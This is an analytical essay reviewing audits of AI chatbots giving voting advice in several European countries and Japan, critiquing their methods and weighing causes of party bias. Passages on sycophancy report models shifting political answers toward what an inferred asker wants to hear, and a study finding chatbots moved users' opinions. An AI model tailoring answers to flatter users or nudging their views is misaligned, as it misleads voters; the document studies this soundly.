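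If every party had the same number of profiles, each should come first in one fifteenth of cases, and any two together in about 13%. The chatbots put two particular parties first more than four times as often as that.

If supporters of the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA made up 13% of the profiles, at most 13% of all answers can have correctly named one of those parties. The chatbots named them in 56% of answers, so at least 43% of all first choices were wrong, even if every other answer was right. For the chatbot that named them in more than 80% of answers, at least two thirds of first choices were wrong.

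These figures are based on the assumption that the right answer for each profile was the party it represented. That may be wrong for some "typical" profiles, since StemWijzer could rank another party first for some typical Christian Democrats. It would be better to compare the chatbots' results with how often StemWijzer and Kieskompas put the two parties first for the same profiles. The fair share would also be higher if the profiles had mirrored the electorate. Reuters gives the parties' poll ratings as 20% and 16%, so an adviser that reproduced the polls would have named one of them in 36% of cases, still 20 points below the chatbots.

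The authority also found that the chatbots almost never put the CDA (the Christian Democrats), the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP or DENK first, even when the profile matched that party's views exactly. Any matching rule in common use would put the party first in that case, unless another party had given the same answers.

A smaller problem with the authority's choice of benchmark is that StemWijzer and Kieskompas often give the same user different advice, and a chatbot can then match only one of them. An auditor who uses both tools should report separately on the profiles for which they agree, because a chatbot's error on those profiles is hard to dispute.

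The audit does not prove that chatbots push voters to the extremes, though it is often cited as proof. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that the political centre was underrepresented, and Al Jazeera lists the liberal parties VVD and D66 among the parties nearer the middle that the chatbots recommended much less often. But the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals and the SGP were also underrepresented, and none of them is centrist. Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on the left absorbed the votes in its corner and one on the right did the same. Polls also showed these two parties on course to win the most seats. A chatbot that sent every left-leaning voter to the largest party on the left, and every right-leaning voter to the largest on the right, would produce this pattern without any preference for extremes.

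The chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, even though it is a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, so size can't be the whole explanation.

Local parties may fare even worse. In March 2026, before the municipal elections, the regulator warned that chatbots ignore these parties, according to NL Times' *voting aid* page.

### What ten runs can show

The Hungarian audit is much smaller, but its design is easier to follow. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group known as Liberties, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini on 23 and 24 March 2026, shortly before Hungary's parliamentary election. According to Liberties' preliminary report, *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), the researchers copied the positions of five parties from a draft questionnaire by Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application. Voksmonitor had not yet opened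 to the public, so the chatbots could not find the matching answers on its website.

The team used a clean browser session for each test, with Hungarian language settings and a connection that appeared to come from Hungary. One prompt listed the views and asked whom to vote for, and the other asked for a percentage match with each party. The team ran each prompt ten times for each of five profiles on two chatbots, for a total of 200 tests. Two researchers coded the replies independently, and the research lead reviewed the cases where they disagreed.

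The preliminary report covers the profiles of Fidesz, then the governing party, and Tisza, its main challenger. The table shows the results for the first prompt, with ten replies in each column.

| | ChatGPT, Tisza profile | ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | Gemini, Tisza profile | Gemini, Fidesz profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the right party first | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Mentioned Tisza at all | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
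| Mentioned parties not running | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

ChatGPT never put Tisza first for a voter who held exactly Tisza's positions. In five of the ten replies it presented the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match, although polls gave it no significant chance of reaching the 5% needed to enter parliament. Gemini consistently identified the Fidesz profile, but ChatGPT did so only half the time, contrary to Liberties' statement that the chatbots identified it consistently.

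Zero Tisza recommendations in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound. If ChatGPT recommends Tisza with probability p, the chance of seeing no such answer in ten independent runs is (1 − p)^10, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.26. For larger samples, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 runs with no Tisza recommendation. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

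Ten runs are still enough to establish a large difference. If Gemini recognised both profiles equally well, a gap as wide as 10 against 1 would appear by chance about once in 8,000 tests, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. On the same assumption, a gap as wide as ChatGPT's 5 against 0 would appear about 3% of the time. The evidence that Gemini treated the two profiles differently is therefore very strong. The evidence for ChatGPT is decent, but another twenty runs would help.

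The audit's main weakness is that it has only one profile for each party, and more runs would not fix this. All ten runs used the same list of views in the same words, so they measure how a chatbot responds to that text. A different list of Tisza's positions, or a voter who agreed with Tisza on most but not all issues, might get a different answer.

Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose a tester uses m profiles and sends each one r times, and let ρ measure how alike the answers to one profile are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different profiles, and 1 if they are always the same. The test then provides about as much information as this many independent answers:

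m × r / (1 + (r − 1) × ρ)

If replies to the same profile have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, 100 replies from 10 profiles run 10 times each give about as much information as 18 independent replies, compared with 100 if each reply comes from a different profile. A tester with a fixed number of runs should therefore use most of them on new profiles and wordings, and repeat each prompt just two or three times to measure the random error. A test needs about 80 independent profiles per party to have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot correctly identifies one party's voters 80% of the time and another's 60%.

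The prompt that asked for percentages gave similar results. ChatGPT scored many parties but never Tisza. For the same Fidesz profile, it put the match with MSZP, the Socialist Party, at 25–35% in one run and 60–70% in another. Gemini scored Tisza in 90% of its replies. It scored Momentum, which was not running, in every reply, but included Mi Hazánk and MKKP, which were running, in fewer than half. A voter who sees a percentage may assume it was calculated the way StemWijzer's are, but a stable formula can't produce scores 35 points apart from identical prompts.

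In 38 of 40 replies to the first prompt, the chatbots brought up parties that were not on the ballot, though Gemini did so only in passing when given the Fidesz profile. This is the most secure finding because it doesn't depend on a matching rule, and anyone can check it against the official list. Future audits could include the same test with little extra work.

Liberties also criticises the chatbots for treating the vote as a matter of agreement on issues and ignoring strategic voting, but its own benchmark measures only agreement on issues. A chatbot that took the 5% threshold into account might well have recommended Tisza over DK, and the audit would have counted this as a correct match even if the chatbot had misjudged Tisza's policies. An audit should either tell the chatbot that only policy agreement counts or have a separate benchmark for strategic advice.

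Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* summarises the full study of all five profiles. Both chatbots often failed to pick the right party even when the views matched its positions exactly, and they usually recognised Fidesz profiles while misplacing those of Tisza. By the time Simon wrote, Tisza had won the election with a two-thirds majority. Liberties does not claim that the chatbots affected the result, but Tisza's victory shows that a chatbot can fail to recommend even the most popular party in the country.

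### A centrist party that chatbots favoured

In Denmark, a centrist party was among the winners. Stephanie Brandl, Mathias Wessel Tromborg and Frederik Hjorth tested several models in February and March 2026 for CAISA, Denmark's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society. The models came from families including ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. The researchers gave them no background material, so the answers reflect what they learned in training. The University of Copenhagen's announcement of the study, *Researchers*, describes two experiments.

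In the first experiment, the models answered a candidate test that the news outlet Altinget had published for the 2022 general election. Their answers were all in the centre or left of centre, close to those of the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. In the second experiment, the models recommended parties to fictitious voters constructed from real candidates' answers. They recommended three parties disproportionately often: the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the centrist Moderates, and Liberal Alliance, which wants lower taxes and a smaller state. Some models never put the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre first.

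The Moderates' result counts against a general rule that chatbots neglect centrist parties. Venstre is one of Denmark's oldest and largest parties, so its result is hard to square with the idea that chatbots favour well-known parties. The two experiments also show why testers shouldn't infer a model's advice from its own opinions. If the models had recommended parties close to their own answers, Liberal Alliance would not have been among the favourites.

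It is less clear how strong the Danish evidence is. The announcement gives no figure for "disproportionately often", and a party's fair share of the recommendations depends on how many of its candidates the researchers used. If a tenth of the profiles came from Moderates, the party should get about a tenth of the recommendations, whatever its share of the vote. Candidates also disagree with their own parties. If a Conservative candidate's answers are closer to Liberal Alliance's programme, the chatbot should perhaps recommend Liberal Alliance, and a test that counts this as an error would confuse party membership with agreement on policy.

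The Danish and Dutch audits differ in country, date, models and profiles, so comparing them can't explain why the centre did well in one and badly in the other. Neither audit shows how well the chatbots served moderate voters. A chatbot can recommend the Moderates too often and still send many moderate voters to other parties, if the extra recommendations go to people who should have been told to vote for another party.

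### Real voters and a distance rule

The largest of the four audits, by Atkinson and Saproza, used data on 6,022 real voters in the 2025 German federal election, taken from the German Longitudinal Election Study. Each voter had given a position from 1 to 11 on three issues: taxes and social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth. They had also rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Gemini 3 Flash, without any information about age or education, and asked which party each person should vote for.

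For the benchmark, they calculated each respondent's congruence with seven parties, using party positions from a 2024 expert survey. For party j, the formula is:

congruence = −(w₁|x₁ − z₁ⱼ| + w₂|x₂ − z₂ⱼ| + w₃|x₃ − z₃ⱼ|)

Here x is the voter's position on an issue, z is the party's position, and w is the importance the voter gives the issue. The score is the negative of the city-block distance weighted by importance, so complete agreement gives 0 and the worst possible match gives −150. The party with the highest score is the right answer.

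Suppose Ria answers 2 on taxes (more services), 10 on immigration (restrict it) and 2 on climate (protect it first). A left-wing party is at 2 on all three issues, a centrist party at 6 and a right-wing party at 10.

| Ria's importance ratings (taxes, immigration, climate) | Left-wing party | Centrist party | Right-wing party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | −24 | −36 | −48 |
| 2, 5, 2 | −40 | −36 | −32 |

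Ria is closest to the left if she rates the three issues as equally important, but closest to the right if she rates immigration much higher than the other two. In the earlier example, she was equally far from all three parties by this kind of distance. The tie disappears here because the German data have no question on crime, where she agrees with the right. Three issues are enough to test whether Gemini can combine positions and priorities, but a voter with mixed views can end up on one side just because an issue is missing.

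Gemini recommended the same party as the formula for about 68% of respondents. They differed most on the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), which Gemini recommended to 29% of respondents and the formula to 19% to 20%. Just under 15% of the sample said they had voted for the AfD, but reported votes are a weaker comparison than the formula because people vote for many reasons besides these three issues and some may hide a vote for the AfD. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2% of respondents, compared with 5% for the formula, and it also recommended the BSW, another small party, less often than the formula did. It recommended the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens about as often as the formula did.

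Most of the errors moved voters between parties in the same political camp. The additional AfD voters were overwhelmingly people whom the formula had matched with the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) or the liberal FDP, and the Social Democrats picked up most of the voters whom Die Linke lost. This resembles the Dutch pattern, in which one party absorbed its neighbours' voters. But on the left, a moderate party gained at the expense of a more radical one, so the German results don't fit the claim that chatbots favour extremes, just as the Danish results don't fit the claim that they neglect the centre. A considerable number of voters also moved across the middle, from the Social Democrats to the Christian Democrats.

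Atkinson and Saproza ran the whole test twice. Gemini recommended the same party both times to 85% of respondents, and the parties' overall shares hardly changed. The 85% figure limits how much of Gemini's 32% disagreement with the formula can be random. If two runs agree 85% of the time, Gemini's most frequent answer for each respondent must account for at least 85% of its answers on average. Random deviations from that answer could explain at most 15 percentage points of the disagreement. At least 17 points must come from respondents for whom Gemini's usual answer differs from the formula's. Repeating the question and taking the most common answer would not correct those cases.

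They may not all be errors. The benchmark is a proximity rule, and a model that followed something closer to a directional rule would also recommend the AfD to more voters with restrictive views on immigration. Gatti's comparison showed that the party positions are uncertain too, especially on immigration and the environment. Using the parties' own answers instead could change the "right" party for many respondents.

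The researchers also compared the party Gemini recommended to each voter with the party that voter had chosen. The recommended party was more congruent for just over half of the voters. A little over a third had already voted for it, and for about 12% the advice would have reduced congruence. The average gain was 7.84 points, equal to about one and a half steps on the 11-point scale for an issue of the highest importance.

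This is the most favourable result in any of the four audits, but the comparison is an easy one. The score counts only three issues, while voters had many other reasons for their choice. The formula itself would, by definition, never reduce anyone's congruence. A crude baseline would be useful, such as always recommending the largest party on the voter's side of the left-right scale. If that also improved congruence for nearly half of voters, Gemini's result would look much less impressive.

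The predicted gain was 43% higher for people with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest, and 32% higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Atkinson and Saproza see this as an advantage over voting advice applications, which mostly reach people who already follow politics. However, the gap between Gemini's choice and the best available party was not clearly related to interest or education. The advice was apparently about equally good for everyone, and the less interested gained more because their own votes had matched their views less well.

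The procedure differs from a real conversation in several ways. The researchers uploaded the respondents in files of 20 and told Gemini to fill in a column with one party name per row. Working through a table might lead the model to apply a crude rule to every row, or to vary its answers so that the column looks plausible, and one respondent's answers might affect the next one's advice. The researchers did not compare the results with advice for respondents sent one at a time, though a few hundred would have been enough to check. According to the paper, Gemini received only preferences and priorities, but the paper also lists each respondent's actual vote among the columns of the data that was split into files. If Gemini saw those votes, they may have influenced its advice. The format also did not allow Gemini to refuse, ask a question or mention a second party. Finally, few voters would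 describe their views on an 11-point scale.

An audit of this type can easily go wrong if the labels on a scale don't match the data. In the paper's description of the survey, the tax scale runs from lower taxes at 1 to more services at 11, but in the prompt it runs the other way. According to a footnote, the researchers reversed the answers to match the expert survey, so the prompt is probably correct. If they had uploaded the original answers with the reversed labels, Gemini would have read every supporter of lower taxes as a supporter of higher ones. A tester can catch such mistakes by adding to every file a few artificial respondents for whom the right answer is obvious.

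### Copied profiles and real voters

The clearest test uses a profile copied from a party's answers. A chatbot that can't identify the CDA from the CDA's own positions has failed, whichever distance measure is used. But passing proves little, because real voters seldom agree with any party on everything, and may have no opinion on some issues and mixed views on others. A chatbot could recognise a complete party programme from a few typical phrases and still do badly with someone who agrees with two thirds of it.

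Using survey respondents avoids that problem, but for many of them the right answer depends on the scoring rule. To limit this effect, a tester can calculate the benchmark with several rules and sets of party positions, then report separately the cases where they all agree. The chatbot's mark should also reflect the size of its error. If the best party scores −36 and the recommended one −37, the advice is almost as good as the best available and shouldn't get the same mark as advice that falls 40 points short.

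Testers can also build profiles between the two kinds. They could start with the CDA's answers and change one at a time, in random order, until a published rule puts another party first. Repeating this with many orders shows how many answers must change before the chatbot stops recommending the CDA, and whether it takes more changes for the PVV. Testing only perfect copies would miss a bias that appears only after the third or fourth change.

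None of the four audits reports separate results for moderate and mixed-view voters, though the German data would allow it. Respondents with three answers near 6 are moderates, and those with left-wing answers on some issues and right-wing answers on others have mixed views. For mixed-view voters, testers also need to decide in advance what counts as a good answer. If no party shares most of Ria's views, the most accurate reply tells her so and explains which parties agree with her on which issues. That reply would fail a test that accepts only the name of one party.

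## Finding out why a chatbot favours some parties

An audit can show that a chatbot recommends one party to too many voters, but the remedy depends on why it does so. Giving the model every party's programme will help if it has the positions wrong, but not if it compares correct positions badly. There are at least five possible causes: the web pages the chatbot finds, wrong or outdated knowledge of the parties, the model's own political leaning, the prominence of some parties in its training text, and a tendency to choose the party with the strongest position on the voter's side of an issue. Researchers have gathered direct evidence on the first three, but the other two are mostly conjecture.

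### Search results and the Japanese Communist Party

If search results are the cause, a chatbot should favour parties whose material it can easily find, and the preference should fade when search is off. *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI with 36,300 invented voter profiles in the week up to Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026. Each prompt gave the voter's sex, region and type of area, and 24 of the 25 versions added a left-leaning or right-leaning view on one of twelve issues. The model had to search the web and name one of eleven parties.

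Policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points and demographic traits by 0.5 to 7. It is right for an adviser to give policy views much more weight, but left-leaning views led to recommendations for the Communist Party far more often than for its rivals on the left. The table shows how many percentage points some of these views added to the chance of a Communist Party recommendation, compared with a profile that gave no view.

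| Left-leaning view | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 | Grok 4.1 (web only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations to politics | 34 | 85 | 88 | 98 |
| Keep the constitution's peace article | 54 | 66 | 37 | 97 |
| Spend on welfare instead of more defence | 58 | 66 | 70 | 74 |
| Cooperate with China | 1 | 60 | 42 | 0 |
| Accept more foreign workers | 1 | -7 | 6 | -1 |
| Remove the consumption tax on food | 5 | -7 | 6 | -2 |

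The pattern is strong but doesn't hold for every issue, and it appears only when the profile includes a policy view. When the profile included none, three of the five models named the governing, conservative Liberal Democrats in 41% to 50% of replies, and only GPT-5 Mini named the Communists in more than 2%.

A voter who gives a single view usually fits several parties equally well. Wherever the Communists take a left-leaning position, at least one other party shares it, most often the Social Democratic Party. So the experiment mainly shows that the models break ties in the same direction. China is an exception, because the Communists answered "neither" when a newspaper asked whether Japan should strengthen relations with China, while the Social Democrats and the centre-right Innovation party agreed that it should. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini mistakenly sent pro-cooperation voters to the Communists.

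Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to which sources the models can read. The Communist Party's website, including its newspaper Akahata, is fully open, but major Japanese newspapers have put up technical barriers against AI companies' web crawlers. On this account, the models then treat the party's pages as journalism. GPT-5 Mini's citations fit this explanation, since party websites were the most-cited type of source in 42% of its replies and national newspapers in only 13%.

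To test the last step, the researchers had four models label 30 web addresses as news or public relations, 100 times each. The models labelled newspapers and broadcasters correctly almost every time, but some labelled certain party pages as news in nearly every run. Akahata is a poor test case because it calls itself a newspaper and is laid out like one, and the researchers accept that labelling it as news isn't clearly an error. The test also doesn't show that a model gives better advice when it labels a page correctly.

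Grok fits this account less well. Newspapers were its main source in 48% of replies, so the barriers can't have kept it away from them entirely, yet it had some of the largest Communist effects.

The runs without search are the more important test. In March 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment on four of the models, with and without search. Without search, left-leaning views still pushed all four towards the Communists. The effect was the same or slightly larger in GPT-4o Mini and Grok, but much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also tested the companies' strongest models at the time. Averaged over the twelve left-leaning views, the effect was 56 points with search and 60 without in GPT-5.4, 46 and 40 in Grok 4.20, and 43 and 42 in Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every request without search. Each of these runs had only 100 profiles, four of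 them without a policy view, so differences of a few points are too small to interpret.

According to *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary by Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), the results "are driven by which sources models can access". That is too strong, because search can't be the main cause in models that show the same pattern without it. Search probably adds to the effect in GPT-5 Mini, which also cited party websites most, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The open website might also have an effect through training, because pages that are open to search tools are often open to the programs that gather training text. To isolate the effect of search, a tester could leave it on and remove only the Communist Party's site from the search results.

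The order of the parties in the prompt could also explain part of the pattern. Every prompt listed the eleven parties in the same order, with the Communists ahead of the two other parties on the radical left. A model that broke ties by choosing the earlier name would favour the Communists over those two. Shuffling the list would have shown whether this happened.

### Wrong or outdated knowledge of the parties

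A chatbot that is wrong about a party's positions will match the wrong voters to that party, even if it reasons well. If such mistakes are the cause, the matching errors should be worst for new parties and for parties whose positions are hard to guess, and they should shrink when the prompt contains the correct positions.

New parties seem to be at a disadvantage. In Hungary, chatbots kept mentioning parties that weren't on the ballot. In Japan, the Centrist Reform Coalition formed through a merger only weeks before the election, so a model without search had no information about it beyond the list in the prompt. This may be one reason left-leaning voters heard so little about it.

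The best evidence on older parties comes from Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *GermanPartiesQA*. They collected 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from eleven German elections between 2021 and 2023, together with the parties' own answers. They asked six commercial models to predict whether a given party would answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", and counted only exact matches. The models did poorly, and worst on the two large centrist parties, the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU). GPT-4o had the highest accuracy. All six models are now several generations old, and newer ones are probably more accurate.

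The following explanation of why the centre is harder is an inference. A model can guess most answers of a party at either end of the political spectrum from the party's general reputation. Guessing works less well for a centre party, which sides with the left on some statements and with the right on others. A model that guesses this way would recognise Green or AfD voters but fail to recognise Christian Democrats. That fits the Dutch Christian Democrats, whom chatbots almost never put first, and the German voters who moved from the CDU/CSU to the AfD in an audit where Gemini had no party positions to work from. It doesn't fit Denmark, where models working from training alone recommended the centrist Moderates too often.

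Another result from the same project suggests how a far-right party could gain from such ignorance. In the 2024 version of the paper, Batzner and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer as Alice Weidel, the AfD's leader in parliament. Its answers were a 56% match for the AfD's, up from 43% without a persona, but a 64% match for those of the CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP. The model's imitation of an AfD politician therefore resembled a mainstream conservative. If a chatbot relies on a similar picture of the AfD when it gives advice, it will rate the party as a fairly good match for ordinary CDU/CSU and FDP voters, the same voters Gemini steered to the AfD in the German audit. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies tested different models, but it would be easy to check.

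The researchers designed these personas to test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In one prompt the user introduced himself ("I am Friedrich Merz", with his party, sex, year of birth and training), and in the other the model was assigned the role ("You are Friedrich Merz"). Sycophancy should affect only the answers to the first prompt, because the second doesn't describe the user. But the two prompts produced almost the same answers. Agreement with the CDU/CSU rose by more than 24% in GPT-4o, by 12% in Cohere's Command R+ and by about 2% in Claude 3 Sonnet. Batzner and colleagues conclude that the models adapt to a described person and that this should not be called sycophancy.

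The data support a weaker conclusion, which is that the test found no flattery but can't rule it out. Both prompts put the same name and party into the text that the model continues, so they could easily produce the same shift for different reasons. Whether the cause is flattery hardly matters to a voter, because a chatbot that learns her party may answer differently either way, even if her views on the issues stay the same.

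### The model's own political answers

A third possibility is that the model steers voters toward parties whose positions match its own answers. Researchers have often measured this match with statements from voting advice applications. On Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, the models' answers lean left. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025), they matched the positions of left-wing parties on more than 75% of the Wahl-O-Mat on average. Kurtulus and Kruspe (2025), in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, put its 38 statements to versions of ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek 100 times each, in German and in English. In both languages, all three models' answers were furthest from the AfD's positions and closest to those of the Greens or the SPD, though Die Linke tied with the Greens in one case. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, found that larger open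 models leaned further left. They found no sign that a Chinese model differed from an American one of similar size, but they compared only one such pair.

Percentages of this kind can overstate agreement. The Wahl-O-Mat gives half a point when one side answers "neutral" and the other doesn't, so a model that always answers "neutral" scores at least 50% with every party. Batzner and colleagues found that Claude 2.1, which mostly declined to take a side, had 57% agreement with the Greens under the Wahl-O-Mat's rule but 14% when only identical answers counted.

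Even a real lean may depend on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models 500 survey questions on which US Democrats and Republicans differ. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When it began with "As a conservative Republican", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%. When asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time.

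A model's account of what an asker wants may not explain its answers, but the shift is large and appeared in all six models. This matters for voting advice because a voter who asks for stricter asylum rules and longer prison sentences has already revealed a lot about herself. A lean that testers measure without telling the model anything about a voter may be much weaker, or gone, when the model advises her.

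Which parties a model seems to favour also depends on the type of question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models the policy questions from Smartvote, the Swiss voting advice application, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models formed a tight group on the centre-left and generally agreed less with parties further to the right. Barmettler then had nine leading models vote on 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026, using the government's official summaries. One refused nearly every time, and the other eight mostly agreed best with the centre and centre-right.

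On Smartvote, these eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. All eight shifted in the same direction, and a model's position on Smartvote didn't predict its votes. Barmettler's preferred explanation is that Smartvote's questions are about principles, while referendums are about specific laws with costs. Left-wing parties more often want change, so a model that is more cautious about concrete bills will agree with them less. Two models were especially cautious. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

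Memory of the referendum results is another serious explanation. GPT-5.4's votes matched the result in 98% of referendums, and some of those results were probably in its training text. Remembering results would largely determine which parties a model agrees with, though Barmettler argues otherwise. A model that repeats the results agrees with each party about as often as that party was on the winning side, and centre parties probably win most often. Models did not do clearly worse on votes held after their release, which counts against memory, but the two models with published figures had only eight such votes each. The change from a four-point scale to yes or no may also account for some of the shift.

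A model's average left-right score can also hide its answers on single issues. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 models with members of the US Congress, Supreme Court justices and 60,000 survey respondents. The models looked moderate on the main partisan dimension compared with members of Congress, but most looked like Democrats compared with ordinary voters, and the most liberal were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Their positions on single issues varied more. For example, Mistral Nemo gave strongly liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion, and strongly conservative ones on gun control and the police. According to the researchers, it looks moderate overall because these opposite extremes cancel out, which makes it a mixed-view respondent like Ria.

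Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They code each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as -1, and measure inconsistency by the variance of a respondent's answers. Because there are only two values, the variance equals 1 minus the square of the average, so it adds no information. A respondent whose answers balance out gets a variance near 1, whether she holds extreme views on both sides or accepts mild proposals and rejects drastic ones from either side. The issue-by-issue comparison is better evidence because it compares, for example, a model's answers on guns with those of strong Republicans on the same questions. But the survey had 46 questions on eight topics, so each topic's score depends on only about six answers.

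Aldahoul and colleagues also tested whether these leanings affect people. They asked 1,500 US respondents four policy questions each. Before answering a random selection of the questions, respondents had to spend at least three minutes chatting with a chatbot that the researchers had chosen for its extreme answers on that topic. Nobody had told the chatbots to persuade, and about two thirds of the messages only asked for information. After chatting, respondents were about 5 percentage points more likely to give the chatbot's answer. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on the police, and it was no larger among people with little interest in politics.

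The comparison group answered after a median of 16 seconds, with nothing to read. Three minutes with a balanced text might also have changed some answers, so the chatbots' leanings may not explain the whole effect. Still, the experiment suggests a kind of influence that none of the audits would detect, because they all fix the voter's views in advance. In a real conversation, a chatbot could change what a voter thinks about immigration and then correctly match her new views to a party.

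### Why a centre-left leaning can't explain the far right's gains

The most common claim about these models is that they lean left, but the most striking results from the Dutch and German audits are extra recommendations for two right-wing parties, the PVV and the AfD. A left lean alone can't explain those results.

Suppose a chatbot ranks parties by a mixture of the voter's agreement with them and its own. With a weight w on its own views, the score for party j is:

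score = (1 − w) × voter's agreement with j + w × model's agreement with j

In the GermanPartiesQA tests, GPT-4o's agreement was 35% with the AfD and 50% with the CDU/CSU. If a voter's agreement is 70% with the AfD and 68% with the CDU/CSU, a model without any leaning would rank the AfD first. But if the model's own views count for a fifth of the score, the AfD gets 63 and the CDU/CSU 64.4, so the model recommends the CDU/CSU. Because the model agrees with the AfD least, its views add less to the AfD's score than to any other party's. The AfD can therefore come first only for voters who already had it first, so a left-leaning model of this kind may recommend the AfD less often than it should, but never more often. The same holds for the PVV if models agree with it least of the Dutch parties, which seems likely.

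The leaning also doesn't explain the German results for left-wing parties. Gemini recommended the Greens about as often as the formula did and Die Linke less than half as often. If the leaning had shaped its advice, it should have recommended both parties more often than the formula did.

A political leaning might still contribute indirectly. For example, if a model's training text describes opponents of immigration mostly as far-right voters, the model may place a Christian Democrat with strict views on asylum further right than she is. The error would then come from a stereotype about voters, and a tester would have to look for that stereotype.

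### Prominent parties and directional reasoning

According to the prominence hypothesis, a model names the parties that appear most often in its training text. In a simple version, the chance of naming a party is proportional to how well it fits the voter's views multiplied by how often it appears in that text. If the Dutch Christian Democrats fit a voter's views three times as well as the PVV, but the PVV appears five times as often, the model will name the PVV five times for every three times it names the Christian Democrats. Prominence should therefore matter most when two parties fit about equally well, as in Japan, and least when a profile copies one party's answers to thirty statements.

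Some results fit the idea that chatbots favour large parties. The two parties that Dutch chatbots favoured led the polls, and in Japan three models named the largest party when given no information about the voter's views. Other results don't fit, such as the frequent recommendations for the young Dutch party JA21 and the neglect of Venstre in Denmark. But a party's size at home may be a poor measure of its presence in the training data. The University of Copenhagen researchers point out that most chatbots were trained mainly on English-language sources, typically American ones. A party that is large in its own country can barely appear in those sources, while a controversial one gets coverage abroad.

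The volume of text about each party can't explain the AfD's gains from the CDU/CSU either, since the CDU/CSU has led most German governments since the war and surely appears in more text. The hypothesis needs to be narrower, namely that a model links a topic with the party best known for it. The model would then answer "AfD" to a voter who mentions immigration, whatever else she believes. If so, its errors should depend on the topic, which an audit could check by moving immigration to the end of the list or leaving it out.

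The other conjecture is that chatbots reason directionally, rewarding parties that take strong positions on the voter's side. The scalar product example showed how such a rule can send a fairly moderate voter to an extreme party. A chatbot that reasoned this way would send conservative voters to the AfD and give centrist parties almost nothing. But it would also send Social Democratic voters to Die Linke, and Gemini did the reverse. In Japan, the Communists and the Social Democrats hold equally strong positions on issues such as defence, so directional reasoning doesn't predict which of the two a chatbot would favour.

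Directional reasoning also cannot explain every Dutch error. Suppose each StemWijzer answer is scored as +1 for agreement, -1 for disagreement and 0 for neither, and a directional rule multiplies the voter's scores by each party's and adds up the results. A voter who copies a party's answers then gets one point with that party for each non-neutral answer, and no other party can score higher. The rule would therefore put the Christian Democrats first, or tied for first, for a voter who copied their answers. The chatbots almost never put them first, even when a profile matched exactly. Directional reasoning could explain this only if the chatbots added their own impression of how strongly each party feels.

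### A test that separates the causes

For each possible cause, the table lists what should reduce the error if that cause is at work, and an audit result that the cause doesn't explain by itself.

| Proposed cause | Change that should reduce the error | Result it doesn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Switch search off or block the favoured party's site | Communist recommendations without search |
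| Poor knowledge of centre parties | Put every party's positions in the prompt | Extra recommendations for the Danish Moderates |
| Model's own leaning | None that is simple; it should help left-wing parties only | Extra recommendations for the PVV and AfD |
| Prominence | Replace party names with letters | Extra recommendations for JA21, too few for Venstre |
| Directional reasoning | Tell the model to choose the closest party | Die Linke's voters going to the SPD |

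No single cause explains the results of all the audits, and there is no reason to expect one to, because the audits covered different countries, models and prompts. Two causes can also combine, as when a model lacks information about a centre party's positions and defaults to a famous name.

A tester can separate the possible causes by sending the same profiles to one model under three conditions, with search off. In the first, the prompt gives only the parties' real names. In the second, it adds each party's position on every statement. In the third, it keeps the positions but replaces the names with letters, in a new random order each time. If the errors shrink between the first and second conditions, poor knowledge probably caused them. If they shrink between the second and third, the names probably caused them, suggesting an effect of prominence or some other association with the name.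 Repeating the first condition with search on shows how search changes the results.

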